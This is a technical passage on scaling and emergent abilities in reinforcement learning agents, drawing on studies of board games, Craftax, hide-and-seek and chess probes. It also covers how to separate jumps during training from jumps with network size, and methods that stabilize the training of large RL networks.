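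They expressed the result as playing strength γ, where Elo = 400 log₁₀ γ and a player's expected score is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Strength grew with network size N, as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. A network ten times as large as its opponent therefore has about 7.6 times the strength and should score about 88%. With the best network size for each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. The trend ended only when the agents approached perfect play.

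Elo can distort such a curve. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. It also depends on which opponents are in the pool. Both studies tested for such distortion. Jones played every agent against a single top-rated agent and got noisier curves of a similar shape. Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four agents only through games against a perfect player weakened to different degrees, and the exponent hardly changed.

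They also tried measuring loss on a fixed dataset, which works well for language models. They labelled positions from random games with the correct evaluation and the best moves, then tested the agents on them. The error in evaluating positions changed little with network size and rose again for larger networks. Loss on a fixed dataset was therefore a poor guide to playing strength, at least when the positions came from games that no competent player would play.

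### Elo for a game with one player

Agents play StarPilot and Craftax without an opponent, so Zheng and colleagues compared their returns on the same 1,024 levels, which were reserved for testing. In each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won it, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers then calculated an Elo score for every agent from the win rates between all pairs, and set a random player's score to zero.

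This procedure discards the size of the difference in points. An agent that beats another by 1 point on a level gets the same credit as one that wins by 30, so an end-of-level bonus can no longer inflate the gap between agents. The choice of what to reward still matters, because if one agent is good at fighting and another at exploring, the points for each activity decide who wins. Elo can also exaggerate small differences. If one agent scores 12 on every level and another scores 11, the first wins every level, and the formula would put their ratings infinitely far apart. An experimenter who finds a jump in Elo should also look at the underlying returns.

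Zheng and colleagues trained networks of several widths on five budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs, with ten runs for each combination. At every budget they estimated the Elo of the best size, and then fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute C:

- StarPilot: Elo = 240.97 log₁₀ C − 3186
- Craftax: Elo = 223.86 log₁₀ C − 1987

A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, which correspond to win rates of 80% and 78% over the earlier agent. The researchers then tested the lines at 10 and 100 times the largest compute budget used to fit them.

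For Craftax at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the law gives 223.86 × 18 − 1987, or about 2,042. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, it gives 223.86 × 19 − 1987, or about 2,266. The published predictions differ slightly because these coefficients are rounded.

| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | 5.8 points too high |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | 11.3 points too high |
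| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | 6.4 points too low |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | 11.4 points too high |

The last column comes from the Elo formula. In Craftax at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the prediction is 80.9 points too high, and 1/(1 + 10^(−80.9/400)) is 0.614. An agent as strong as predicted would therefore have beaten the real one on about 61% of levels, compared with 50% if the prediction had been perfect.

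These are good predictions for a hundredfold extrapolation, but both lines were too high at the largest budget. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points. This comparison is slightly unfair, because at 10¹⁸ FLOPs the researchers tried many network sizes, but at 10¹⁹ they tried only the one that their law for network size recommended. Measured from the recommended size's score at 10¹⁸ (2062.8), the gain is still only 123 points, little more than half of what the line implies. Any departure from the trend was therefore a slowdown rather than an emergent jump.

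Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to the average return. In StarPilot it matched the data but extrapolated worse than Elo. In Craftax it didn't match the data, and the prediction for 10¹⁸ FLOPs was far off. They attribute this to the uneven rewards. A line through the returns of agents that mostly complete 1-point achievements contains no information about when agents will be able to complete the 5- and 8-point ones. The agents trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs reached 54.0% of the maximum, about 122 of 226 points, while the best earlier published result was 20.6%. The new agents had also played 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one, so the difference between the two returns need not reflect a leap.

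### What board positions have in common with words

If an Elo curve is smooth, we can ask whether agents improve for the same reason as language models. In the quantization model, language models learn skills in order of frequency, and these frequencies follow a power law. Word frequencies also follow one, Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the n-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n.

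Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the pattern in board games too. In the games their agents played during training, the frequency of the n-th most common position was proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Even random play produces roughly this distribution, because games branch. Suppose each turn offers b moves and the players choose at random. After d moves there are b^d possible positions, and each occurs in one game out of b^d. The position with rank b^d therefore has a frequency of about 1/b^d, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank.

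Two findings support the comparison with language. The agents judged the most common positions most accurately, although these come early in the game and are the hardest to calculate. Larger networks improved the accuracy further. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the agents chose their moves in test games, the distribution of positions changed, and so did the exponent that relates playing strength to network size.

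Other findings fit the quantization model less well. If positions were skills in the model's sense, a network's error should be low for common positions and jump at some rank. The measured error rose gradually, probably because positions are not independent skills, since one idea about the centre of the board helps in thousands of them. The relation between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the model implies a straight line. The model also requires frequencies that fall slightly faster than 1/n, but those in the training games fell at that rate or more slowly.

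The largest discrepancy appeared in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, and in checkers. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Because both games remove pieces from the board, many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common. In Oware, the larger networks judged these endings more accurately and openings less accurately. This weakened their play, since AlphaZero's search can usually solve an ending without help from the network. During training, the largest network's average error fell, which hid the fact that its error on openings first fell and then rose again as it forgot what it had learned. The quantization model does not allow for a larger network losing its most common skills.

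### An abrupt change under a smooth total

Zheng and colleagues found a similar reversal in Craftax. They compared two network sizes at several compute budgets and expected the larger one to stay ahead once it took the lead. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵.

They then looked at individual achievements. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, networks of either size rarely entered the dungeon, and they progressed mainly by fighting better. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the agents were entering the dungeon and had stopped fighting. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first floor the way down is always open. It lies inside a mountain, surrounded by stone, so it is harder to reach than an enemy. This is probably why the agents learned to fight first and only later discovered a better source of points that required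 no fighting.

This exchange favoured the smaller network for a while. An agent needs more capacity to add a second skill to its first, but it can reuse the capacity it has if the second skill replaces the first. The smaller network can also train on more frames for the same compute, twice as many if it needs half the FLOPs per frame. Zheng and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. Locking the door on the first floor would test it directly, since the agents would then need both skills at once.

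Matthews and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off two years earlier. Their agent with a memory had the highest return of those compared, but it became worse at defeating zombies as training went on and had the lowest success rate against them. Zombies live only on the surface, and the agent was spending its time underground, where achievements are worth more.

The Elo law for Craftax does not show any of this. Its data begin at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, just above the crossover. If the line were extended downwards, it would rise by 107 points from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁴, as it does for any other threefold increase. To find out whether an ability appears suddenly, an experimenter therefore has to measure that ability itself, for instance as the share of episodes in which the agent enters the dungeon, and plot it beside the total.

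### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues compare what happened in Craftax to a problem called ray interference. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* that learning can stall when progress on one part of a task undoes progress on another and the agent is also learning from experience that its own behaviour produces.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action right in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that the agent chooses correctly in situations 1 and 2. The agent shares one weight between the situations, a general leaning towards one of the actions, so learning the right answer in one pushes it towards the wrong answer in the other. If it learns by trial and error, the probabilities change at the rates

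dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab and dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab

where a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5. Then a is 0.09 and b is 0.25, so J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁ falls at about 0.006. The stronger skill improves at the expense of the weaker one. Once J₂ is close to 1, b is close to zero and J₁ can grow, but very slowly. At J₁ = 0.05 its rate is about 0.005, because an agent that rarely chooses the right action rarely gets the reward for it. Total performance stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs again.

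If a teacher instead supplies the right action each time, as a text supplies the next word, J₁ would rise from the same starting point at a rate of about 0.12 and J₂ at about 0.03, so the weaker skill would catch up. The two skills still compete for the shared weight, but in this example the plateau disappears. A step in an agent's learning curve can therefore come from how the agent gathers its data.

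When the task had eight situations, the agents in these experiments typically learned about three together and the rest one at a time, with a longer plateau before each. Averaging over many runs tends to hide these plateaus, so Schaul and colleagues recommend looking at single runs and recording each part of the task separately. If progress on one part stalls while another improves, then resumes afterwards, interference is a likely cause. If so, training a separate network for each part, or training on a fixed set of experience, should remove the plateaus. The researchers also note that many deep RL agents show no plateaus, even on complex tasks.

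Zheng and colleagues argue against a single scaling law for all RL environments because of the Craftax crossover. The crossover depended on an open door, the points for going through it and how the agents learned, so another game or algorithm could produce a different pattern. Their evidence comes from two games and one actor-critic algorithm, which is too little to show how common such crossovers are, but it does show that a trend can hold over a ten-thousandfold range of compute and still fail just below that range. A smooth curve or a jump in one game is therefore weak evidence that another game will show the same.

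## Separate a jump during training from a jump with size

In Craftax, networks of both sizes began to enter the dungeon at about the same compute, so this was a jump during training. Much of what researchers call emergent in reinforcement learning is also behaviour that a network of fixed size lacks for a long time and then acquires quickly. The learning curve looks like the graph of an emergent ability, but its horizontal axis is time. It shows only one model size, whereas Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones.

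### Why rare rewards produce a sudden rise

A policy with only one weight can already show a sudden rise. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the right one earns 1 point and the wrong one nothing. A softmax, the function that turns weights into probabilities, gives the right action the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the policy's weight. The speed of learning follows in four steps:

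1. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
2. A small change in θ changes p at the rate dp/dθ = p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1.
3. Gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. With a learning rate of 1, dθ/dt = p(1 − p).
4. The probability therefore changes at the rate dp/dt = (dp/dθ)(dθ/dt) = (p(1 − p))².

These are the equations behind ray interference, reduced to one situation so that no second skill can interfere. To find how long learning takes, rearrange the last equation to dt = dp/(p²(1 − p)²) and integrate. The time from p₀ to p₁ is F(p₁) − F(p₀), where

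F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

F(0.001) is about −1,013, F(0.5) is 0 and F(0.9) is about 13, so an agent that starts at p = 0.001 takes about 1,013 time units to reach 0.5 and only about 13 more to reach 0.9. An agent that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.5 after about 108 time units.

A teacher who always supplies the right action removes the plateau, as in the example of ray interference. Training then follows the gradient of ln p instead of p, so dθ/dt = 1 − p and dp/dt = p(1 − p)². This rate lacks the extra factor of p that Schaul and colleagues say arises because the agent's data depend on its own choices.

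| Probability of the right action | Time by trial and error | Time with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 501 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 905 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 1,026 | 18.1 |

Learning by trial and error, the agent spends about half its time going from 0.1% to 0.2%, a change too small to notice on a graph. It later goes from 10% to 90% in less than 3% of the total time, even though the equation has no term for network size.

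The calculation uses average updates. A real agent that starts at p = 0.001 needs 1,000 attempts on average to earn its first reward, and that reward will come much earlier with some seeds than with others.

With more than two actions, the agent can also get stuck on a mediocre one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, in which the worst starts with a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two values swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. In *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, Walton (2020) derives a bound for any number of actions, in which the guaranteed speed of improvement is proportional to the square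 of the best action's probability.

### The learning rule and the tasks can remove the plateau

Changing the learning rule can shorten these plateaus, which suggests that they do not come from a shortage of parameters. Mei and Osband (2026) changed only the rule in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Their rule weights each update by how much better the action turned out than expected, multiplied by how unlikely the policy was to choose it, so a rare success counts for more. They proved that, for choices among any fixed number of actions, a limiting form of this rule escapes a bad policy in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the better action. Odds of 1,000 to 1 then take roughly three times as long as odds of 10 to 1, rather than a hundred times as long. The proof does not cover neural networks that share weights between situations, but one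 such network, trained to label handwritten digits by trial and error, also recovered faster from bad starts.

The choice of training tasks also matters. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems that require several steps in sequence, with a reward only for the right final answer. They analysed a one-layer transformer that could already do each step and had to learn to chain them. When trained only on long problems, it almost never reached the right answer at first, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

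On a mixture of short and long problems, the result depended on the gaps between the lengths. If each level was only slightly longer than the one before, success on one made the next learnable and the reward rose steadily. If the next level was many times longer, the reward stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Experiments with multiplication showed the same contrast. When the mixture had only a few, widely spaced numbers of digits, performance on the harder problems improved late and suddenly, or not at all. This work concerns language models that already have the basic skills, so it may not describe an agent that starts from random weights. But it shows that an experimenter can create or remove a jump without changing the network.

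### An agent that learns in stages

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found jumps during the training of a deep RL agent. The agent is a simulated mouse that moves through an empty 11 × 11 grid and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps it takes. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The policy network has 15 convolutional layers.

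In a typical run, the agent went through three stages:

- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if that was on the way.
- It went straight to the cheese.

The agent kept each of the first two policies for a long time, then switched quickly to the next. The grid has only 14,520 possible situations, so the team could calculate the exact regret, which is the difference between the agent's expected return and the best possible one. A small test set therefore can't explain these jumps. Not every run went through every stage, and the stages depended on the tasks. When the cheese could be anywhere in every episode, the agent had no reason to prefer the corner and skipped the stages that favour it.

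Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which is low if many nearby settings of the weights produce almost equally good behaviour. In their idealised model of learning, the favoured policy after n episodes is the one with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ ln n

A simple policy can be favored at first, but the regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a more complex policy with lower regret is eventually favored instead. The switch comes when n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If the complex policy's λ is higher by 20, the switch comes after about 1,460 episodes when that policy lowers regret by 0.1, and after about 19,800 when it lowers regret by only 0.01.

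As the model predicts, the estimated λ rose sharply whenever the regret dropped. Nobody has yet worked out exactly how the idealised model relates to ordinary training. The experiments used one very simple game and varied the discount factor and the placement of the cheese, but not the network architecture, so they provide no evidence about the effect of size.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes transformers that learn abruptly even when every training example is new, so abrupt learning does not require memorising a fixed dataset.

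### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of successive jumps in an RL agent comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if any was seen, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

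| New strategy | Approximate episodes so far | What made it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training | The reward for seeing or staying hidden |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | Seekers had learned to chase them |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into shelters | 100 million | Shelters blocked their view |
| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | Seekers were using the ramps |
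| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million | They could no longer move the ramps |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later still | Seekers were riding the boxes |

All these strategies appeared in a model with 1.6 million parameters. The other team's latest strategy determined which skills were worth learning, so the network may already have been able to learn a skill that appeared late. Seekers gain little from riding a box, for instance, while they can still push a ramp up to the shelter. The number of stages also depended on the range of situations. When Baker and colleagues removed the interior walls and fixed the team sizes, boxes and starting positions, the agents developed only two stages.

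Baker and colleagues write that scale "plays a critical role" in this progression. Their experiment varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience behind each update of the weights, not the size of the network. With the default batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents learned to lock away the ramps within 34 hours. With 32,000, they needed more time but only slightly more episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged, so the experiment shows a threshold in batch size for one model.

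The networks in this study used attention to combine information about objects. A simpler network that pooled the information needed more episodes to learn ramp defence, so attention made learning more efficient but was not the source of the new strategies.

The reward was a poor measure of these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

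### Chess concepts and plans inside a network

Abilities can also appear abruptly inside a network. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues saved copies of a chess network throughout a million training steps. For each layer of each copy, they trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates a human concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the concept can be read from that layer.

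Many concepts started to become more readable at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. They arrived in a rough order:

- Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the network learned that having more valuable pieces matters.
- From about 32,000 steps, its evaluations also reflected king safety, threats and the mobility of pieces.
- Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it adopted standard openings. It took up the common first move of the king's pawn within a window of about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

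The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between saved copies without having seen these results. He found that the copy from 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, while the copy from 32,000 steps judged it soundly. In a second training run, concepts developed very similarly.

The network had 20 blocks of layers throughout training. McGrath and colleagues caution that the timing of the rise depends on the training settings. For example, the games came from a copy of the network that the program refreshed every 1,000 steps, and a different refresh rate would shift the rise. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

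*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether an agent uses the plans that probes find in its network. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes could read from the network which way the agent would later move and push boxes. When the researchers altered this plan to favour a longer walking route, the agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of the test levels, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar strength had this effect in only about 30% of levels.

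They also examined the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when it had to stand still for five steps before moving. Planning emerged here in the sense that it developed during training without anyone building it in. Whether a smaller network would also have learned to plan is a separate question.

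### How to tell training time from size

To answer that question, an experimenter has to compare networks of several sizes and record each network's final performance and how long it takes to improve.

1. Choose a direct measure of the ability and a level that counts as having it, such as success in 50% of episodes.
2. Train at least four or five sizes with several seeds each. Continue well past the longest plateau that any successful run has shown.
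3. For every run, record the final performance and the time-to-rise, which is the number of environment steps before the run reaches the chosen level. If a run never reaches it, record how long the run lasted.
4. Plot both quantities against network size, with a point for every run.

The two plots can combine in four ways:

| Final performance | Time-to-rise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every size | Similar at every size | The jump comes from training time, and size has little to do with it |
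| Similar at every size | Shorter in larger networks | Larger networks learn the ability sooner, but smaller ones learn it too |
| Jumps at a certain size | Similar in all sizes that succeed | Good evidence of a jump with size |
| Jumps at a certain size | Gets much longer as size falls towards the threshold | The smaller networks may only need more training |

If performance falls at the largest sizes, the larger networks may have trained badly, and the comparison can't yet separate size from failed training.

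Neumann and Gros carried out much of this test with their Connect Four and Pentago agents, whose Elo rose smoothly, without a jump. They also compared agents of different sizes at earlier points in training. Elo plotted against size on a logarithmic scale already formed a straight line, but a flatter one. The line steepened as training continued and then settled, so a short experiment would have underestimated how much size eventually helps. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions.

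Their agents kept improving well after their network size had stopped being the most efficient use of compute. This matters when reusing data from a study of intrinsic performance, because most agents on a compute-efficient frontier are only partly trained, and each point may come from a different network size and training length. A jump along the frontier could therefore come from a change in either size or training length.

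### When a larger network only leaves the plateau sooner

The most misleading case is when networks of every size eventually learn the ability, but larger ones learn it sooner. Under a fixed training budget, a smooth gain in learning speed can then look like a threshold in network size.

Suppose that four networks all follow the plateau equation from p = 0.001, and that doubling the width doubles the speed of learning. The equation then gives these success rates after three different budgets:

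| Width | Time to reach 50% | After 150 time units | After 300 | After 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,013 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 128 | 506 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 256 | 253 | 0.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 512 | 127 | 99.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An experimenter who stops training after 300 time units will report that the ability appears between widths of 128 and 256. Stopping after 150 would put the threshold between 256 and 512, and stopping after 1,200 would show no threshold. If an apparent threshold moves to smaller networks as the training budget grows, the experimenter may therefore be mistaking a jump during training for a jump with size. More seeds would not reveal the mistake, since every run of the smaller networks would still be on the plateau.

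The unit of the budget also matters. Doubling the width of a plain network roughly quadruples the compute per step, so the network of width 512 uses about 64 times as much per step as the one of width 64. If time is measured in environment steps, the wider network reaches 50% in an eighth of the steps but uses about eight times the compute. With equal compute, the narrow network would therefore reach 50% first, and the ability would seem to disappear as networks grow.

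Hide-and-seek is a real example of this ambiguity, although network size was not the cause. Baker and colleagues normally gave the critic complete information about the world during training. When they let the critic see only what the agent could see, the agents learned to use ramps but did not learn to lock them away "in the allotted time". We can't tell from this result whether they would have learned to do so with more training.

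Since no finite run can prove that a plateau will last forever, an experimenter can try to shorten the wait and see whether the small network then succeeds. In the two-action example, raising the initial success rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the time to reach 50% from 1,013 to 108. In a game, starting some episodes close to the reward or adding tasks of intermediate difficulty could have a similar effect. If the small network then learns the ability and keeps it on the original task, its size was not the obstacle. If it still fails, the case for a threshold in size is stronger, though training may have failed for some other reason.

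The distinction matters for forecasting even if the small network would need a thousand times more training than anyone can afford. A developer with a fixed budget would then see the ability only in the larger network. But if size only shortens the plateau, a better learning rule or an easier sequence of tasks could produce the same ability in an existing network, and someone who watches only for larger networks would miss it.

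## Make sure the larger network was able to learn

If a larger agent shows no new ability, this tells us something about size only if its training worked, and in deep RL it often didn't. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, trained agents to control simulated robots from camera images. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000. These are average scores over ten seeds:

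| Task | Small network | Larger network | Same larger network, stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Hopper Stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher Easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |
| Cup Catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Cartpole, rare rewards | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |

The last two columns differ only in a rule that limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. An experimenter who saw every column but the last would conclude that agents lose the ability to walk or stand as their networks grow. Even with ten seeds, the experimenter would have missed the mistake, because the network without the rule did badly in almost every run.

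### Depth did more harm than width

In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021) tested depth and width separately on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm, to train networks with 1 to 16 layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer. At 256 units per layer, performance got worse as they added layers. With two layers, performance improved consistently as they made the layers wider, and width helped at almost every depth.

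Having too many parameters can't explain this. A network with two layers of 2,048 units did better than one with 16 layers of 256 units, even though it has about 4.2 million weights between its hidden layers and the deeper one has about 1 million. Ota and colleagues found that the deeper network had a much more rugged loss surface, which makes it harder for training to find good weights.

Bjorck and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers in their agents from two to four. Performance improved on some of their 15 tasks and fell on many others. They then used the design of a transformer's feed-forward layers, which works well in very deep language models, but performance often fell, sometimes to almost nothing.

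When Bjorck and colleagues checked a task where the larger network failed, they found that its loss on the experience in the replay buffer rose dramatically, so the network could not fit even the data it had. The gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights, also grew and showed large spikes. Researchers had suspected that large networks overfit by memorizing the limited experience in the buffer, but that would have made the loss very low.

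### Why training breaks down

Many critics estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s, instead of V(s). Training then reduces the squared temporal-difference (TD) error:

(r + γQ̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here a′ is the agent's next action and Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. The delay makes the target steadier, but errors in the critic's estimates can still feed back into the target and grow.

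Suppose a critic has a single weight w. It values situation s at w and the next situation, s′, at 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. With γ = 0.99 and no delay, an update goes as follows:

1. The target for s is 0 + 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w.
2. The error is 1.98w − w = 0.98w.
3. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 0.098w, so the update multiplies it by 1.098.

After 100 such updates, a weight that started at 1 reaches about 11,500. The episode ends without reward after s′, so an update from s′ would multiply w by 0.6. With one of these for every five updates from s, w shrinks, but with one for every six it still grows. Whether the critic converges therefore depends on the contents of the replay buffer, which change with the agent's policy.

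A larger network does not have to make this problem worse, since it has the capacity to estimate the values of s and s′ separately. But depth adds another problem. In SAC and similar algorithms, the training program calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor accordingly. This signal passes back through every layer of the critic. If each layer can amplify it by a factor of 1.5, two layers can amplify it about 2-fold, four layers 5-fold and 16 layers 657-fold. Bjorck and colleagues attribute the instability they saw to passing the signal through the critic.

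Long training brings a third problem, plasticity loss. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) define it broadly as the value network's inability to fit targets that appear later in training. Researchers associate it with many updates and large weights. An update that moves the weights by 0.1 changes a weight vector of length 10 by 1%, but one of length 100 by only 0.1%, so the network can become slower to change its behaviour as its weights grow.

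Plasticity loss often comes with two visible changes inside the network:

- **Inactive units** output almost nothing, whatever the input, so they contribute little to the network's answers. A network with many of them is effectively smaller than its parameter count.
- **Collapsing representations** give many situations similar internal descriptions. Researchers measure this by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features of a layer vary. If 512 units all rise and fall together, their effective rank is 1.

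### Limiting what each layer can amplify

Spectral normalization, the stabilizing rule in the opening table, is meant to keep the signal from the critic to the actor from exploding. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. A normalized layer can then amplify a signal by a factor of at most about 1, so the signal no longer grows as layers are added. Bjorck and colleagues normalized every linear layer in the actor and critic except the first and last.

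With a SAC-based agent, the larger normalized network outscored the original small one on all 15 tasks. The biggest gain, from 149 to 621, came on a task where the agent must swing up a pole and earns a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. The results varied widely between seeds. Eight failures near zero and two successes at about 740 would produce roughly the small network's mean and spread, so the improvement may largely reflect a higher share of successful runs. This comparison changed both size and normalization, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

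Spectral normalization was not enough on harder tasks. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, compared three network designs within their own algorithm, BRO, on simulated dogs from the same suite:

| Measurement | BRO's own design | Spectral normalization | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Gradient norm | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
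| Average value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

The dogs can earn at most 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the other two networks' average estimates were impossibly high. Spectral normalization kept the gradients moderate, but the TD error was still enormous. Nauman and colleagues conclude that it is hard to name a single cause when an agent fails to train.

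### Residual connections and normalization

BRO combines residual connections with layer normalization. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so information and gradients can bypass the block. Layer normalization rescales the activity within a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Activities of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do activities of 200, 400 and 600. This keeps a layer's output from growing without limit.

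A typical block computes

x_new = x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

where x is the block's input and MLP is a pair of ordinary layers.

BRO also shrinks the weights slightly at each update and periodically resets all of them to random values, which counteracts plasticity loss. The agent keeps its replay buffer, so it can relearn from its earlier experience. Nauman and colleagues tested critics with 0.55 to 26 million parameters. Performance rose with size up to about 5 million and then levelled off. Enlarging the actor helped little and sometimes reduced performance. The architecture also performed poorly in standard SAC, without BRO's other changes to the algorithm.

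In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) changed only the network in SAC. SimBa normalizes each input, such as a joint angle, by its running mean and spread, passes the inputs through residual blocks, and normalizes again before the output. On three humanoid tasks, they enlarged the actor and critic from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. A plain network got worse as it grew, while SimBa kept improving.

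Lee and colleagues also tested SimBa's components on a harder set of dog and humanoid tasks. Adding only residual connections to a plain network raised the average return by about 50 points, and adding only layer normalization raised it by about 150. Adding all the components together raised it by 550. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias towards simple functions. Designs that produced smoother functions before training also scaled better, though this correlation does not rule out other explanations.

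Bjorck and colleagues' failed network also had residual connections and layer normalization. It differed from SimBa in several ways, such as working from images and having no normalization just before its output. Having the right components therefore doesn't guarantee that a network trained well.

A successor, SimbaV2, introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), controls the weights more strictly by rescaling the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. It does the same to the features inside the network, and it rescales rewards so that tasks with large rewards don't produce large gradients. These changes keep the effective learning rate, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, steady throughout training. In the original SimBa, this ratio rose in the earlier layers and fell in the output layers.

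Over 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 reached an average normalized score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. On five difficult humanoid tasks, the two designs performed about equally with a critic of 0.3 million parameters, but as the critic grew towards 17.8 million, SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 continued to improve. Someone who tested only SimBa could have mistaken a limit of its design for a limit on what larger networks can achieve.

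### Turning value estimates into a classification problem

With a squared-error loss, the correction grows in proportion to the error. If the critic estimates 3 and the target is 13, the error is 10, but if noise raises the target to 1,013, the error is 1,010 and that single example can dominate an update.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) replaced this loss with the kind that language models use. The critic outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, and its estimate is the average of those values, weighted by probability. If the values are 0, 10, 20 and so on, a target of 13 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 10 and 0.3 on 20, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. The version that worked best spreads the probability over about six neighbouring values.

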